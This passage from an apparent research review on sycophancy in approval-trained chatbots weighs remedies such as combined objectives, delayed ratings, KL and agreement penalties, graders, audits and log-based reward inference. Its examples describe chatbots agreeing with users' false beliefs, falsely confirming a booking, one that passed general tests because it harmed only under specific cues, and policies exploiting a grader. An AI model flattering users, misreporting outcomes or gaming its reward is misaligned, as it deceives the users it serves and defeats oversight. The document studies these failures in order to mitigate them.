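Combining several objectives is the most common remedy, and it has had mixed results. As hearts were given more weight in its reward, Han and colleagues' chatbot earned more of them but became less helpful, even though helpfulness kept the largest weight. In a weighted sum, enough approval can always make up for a less helpful answer. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply is helpful enough. If the helpfulness model were reliable, this would stop approval from making up for an unhelpful reply, but they did not test the idea.

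Delayed ratings would reflect users' interests more closely. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should train language models for users' well-being rather than short-term approval, and OpenAI similarly plans to weight long-term satisfaction. Neither provides experimental evidence that this works. Delay should help when users later discover the facts on their own. For example, a user who was told that a failed hotel booking had succeeded will find out at the hotel. Delay may not help if the assistant has changed the user's standards. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced that she was right about a quarrel may still be pleased with the advice a month later because she never heard the other side.

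A KL penalty limits drift from the starting model, and in the example above a strong penalty held agreement to 23%. But if the starting model is already as sycophantic as those Yang and colleagues tested, the penalty helps preserve that sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction. It subtracts an amount $\lambda$ from the score of every reply that agrees with a false belief, where

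$$\lambda = \beta \ln \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

if this is positive, and 0 otherwise. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.2, which cancels the gap and brings agreement back to its original 20%. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing any increase in agreement, but did not train a model with it. They report that an earlier study reduced sycophancy by penalising agreement in this general way.

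To apply the penalty, a developer needs software that detects when a user is wrong and when a reply endorses the mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the majority of human judges on 275 of 299 examples, which is good for measuring sycophancy. Using it as part of a reward would be riskier, because a policy could learn to produce replies that the grader misjudges.

*Audits before release* have the most direct support from the GPT-4o episode, where testers noticed something that user trials had missed. Audits work only if they include conversations that reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues' harmful chatbot passed general tests because they lacked the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour. An audit without user profiles would miss the 7-point increase that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured. Auditors would therefore need to test replies to different kinds of users,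 including vulnerable ones, and read conversations from training.

### When nobody asked the user

Unlabelled logs make it harder to notice that users' approval and interests have diverged. A developer who doubts a thumbs-up can ask the user whether she still agrees with it, but a log records only actions, which the developer has assumed to be in her interest. If someone returns every night to a chatbot that takes her side in a quarrel, inverse reinforcement learning could infer that she values being told she is right. A method like ISO would then change the system to tell her so more often, and infer the next reward from behaviour the system had already influenced. The inferred reward could therefore rise because the service had improved or because its users had changed.

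Logs can also be better evidence than ratings, because they sometimes record consequences that appear only after the user has given a rating. A user may give a false booking confirmation a thumbs-up, but the log could also show her returning the next day to complain that she has no room. The log would miss harm that she never reported, such as a break with her sister that followed the assistant's advice. How misleading a log is therefore depends partly on whether the service records any later sign of the harm.

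A company could ask randomly chosen users, a week after they received advice from the assistant, whether it served them well, and compare their answers with its inferred reward. With 400 answers, the margin of error on the share who say yes would be at most about 5 percentage points. But if 2% of users were as susceptible as those in Williams and colleagues' simulation, the sample would include only about eight of them, and some might still be grateful for the advice that harmed them.
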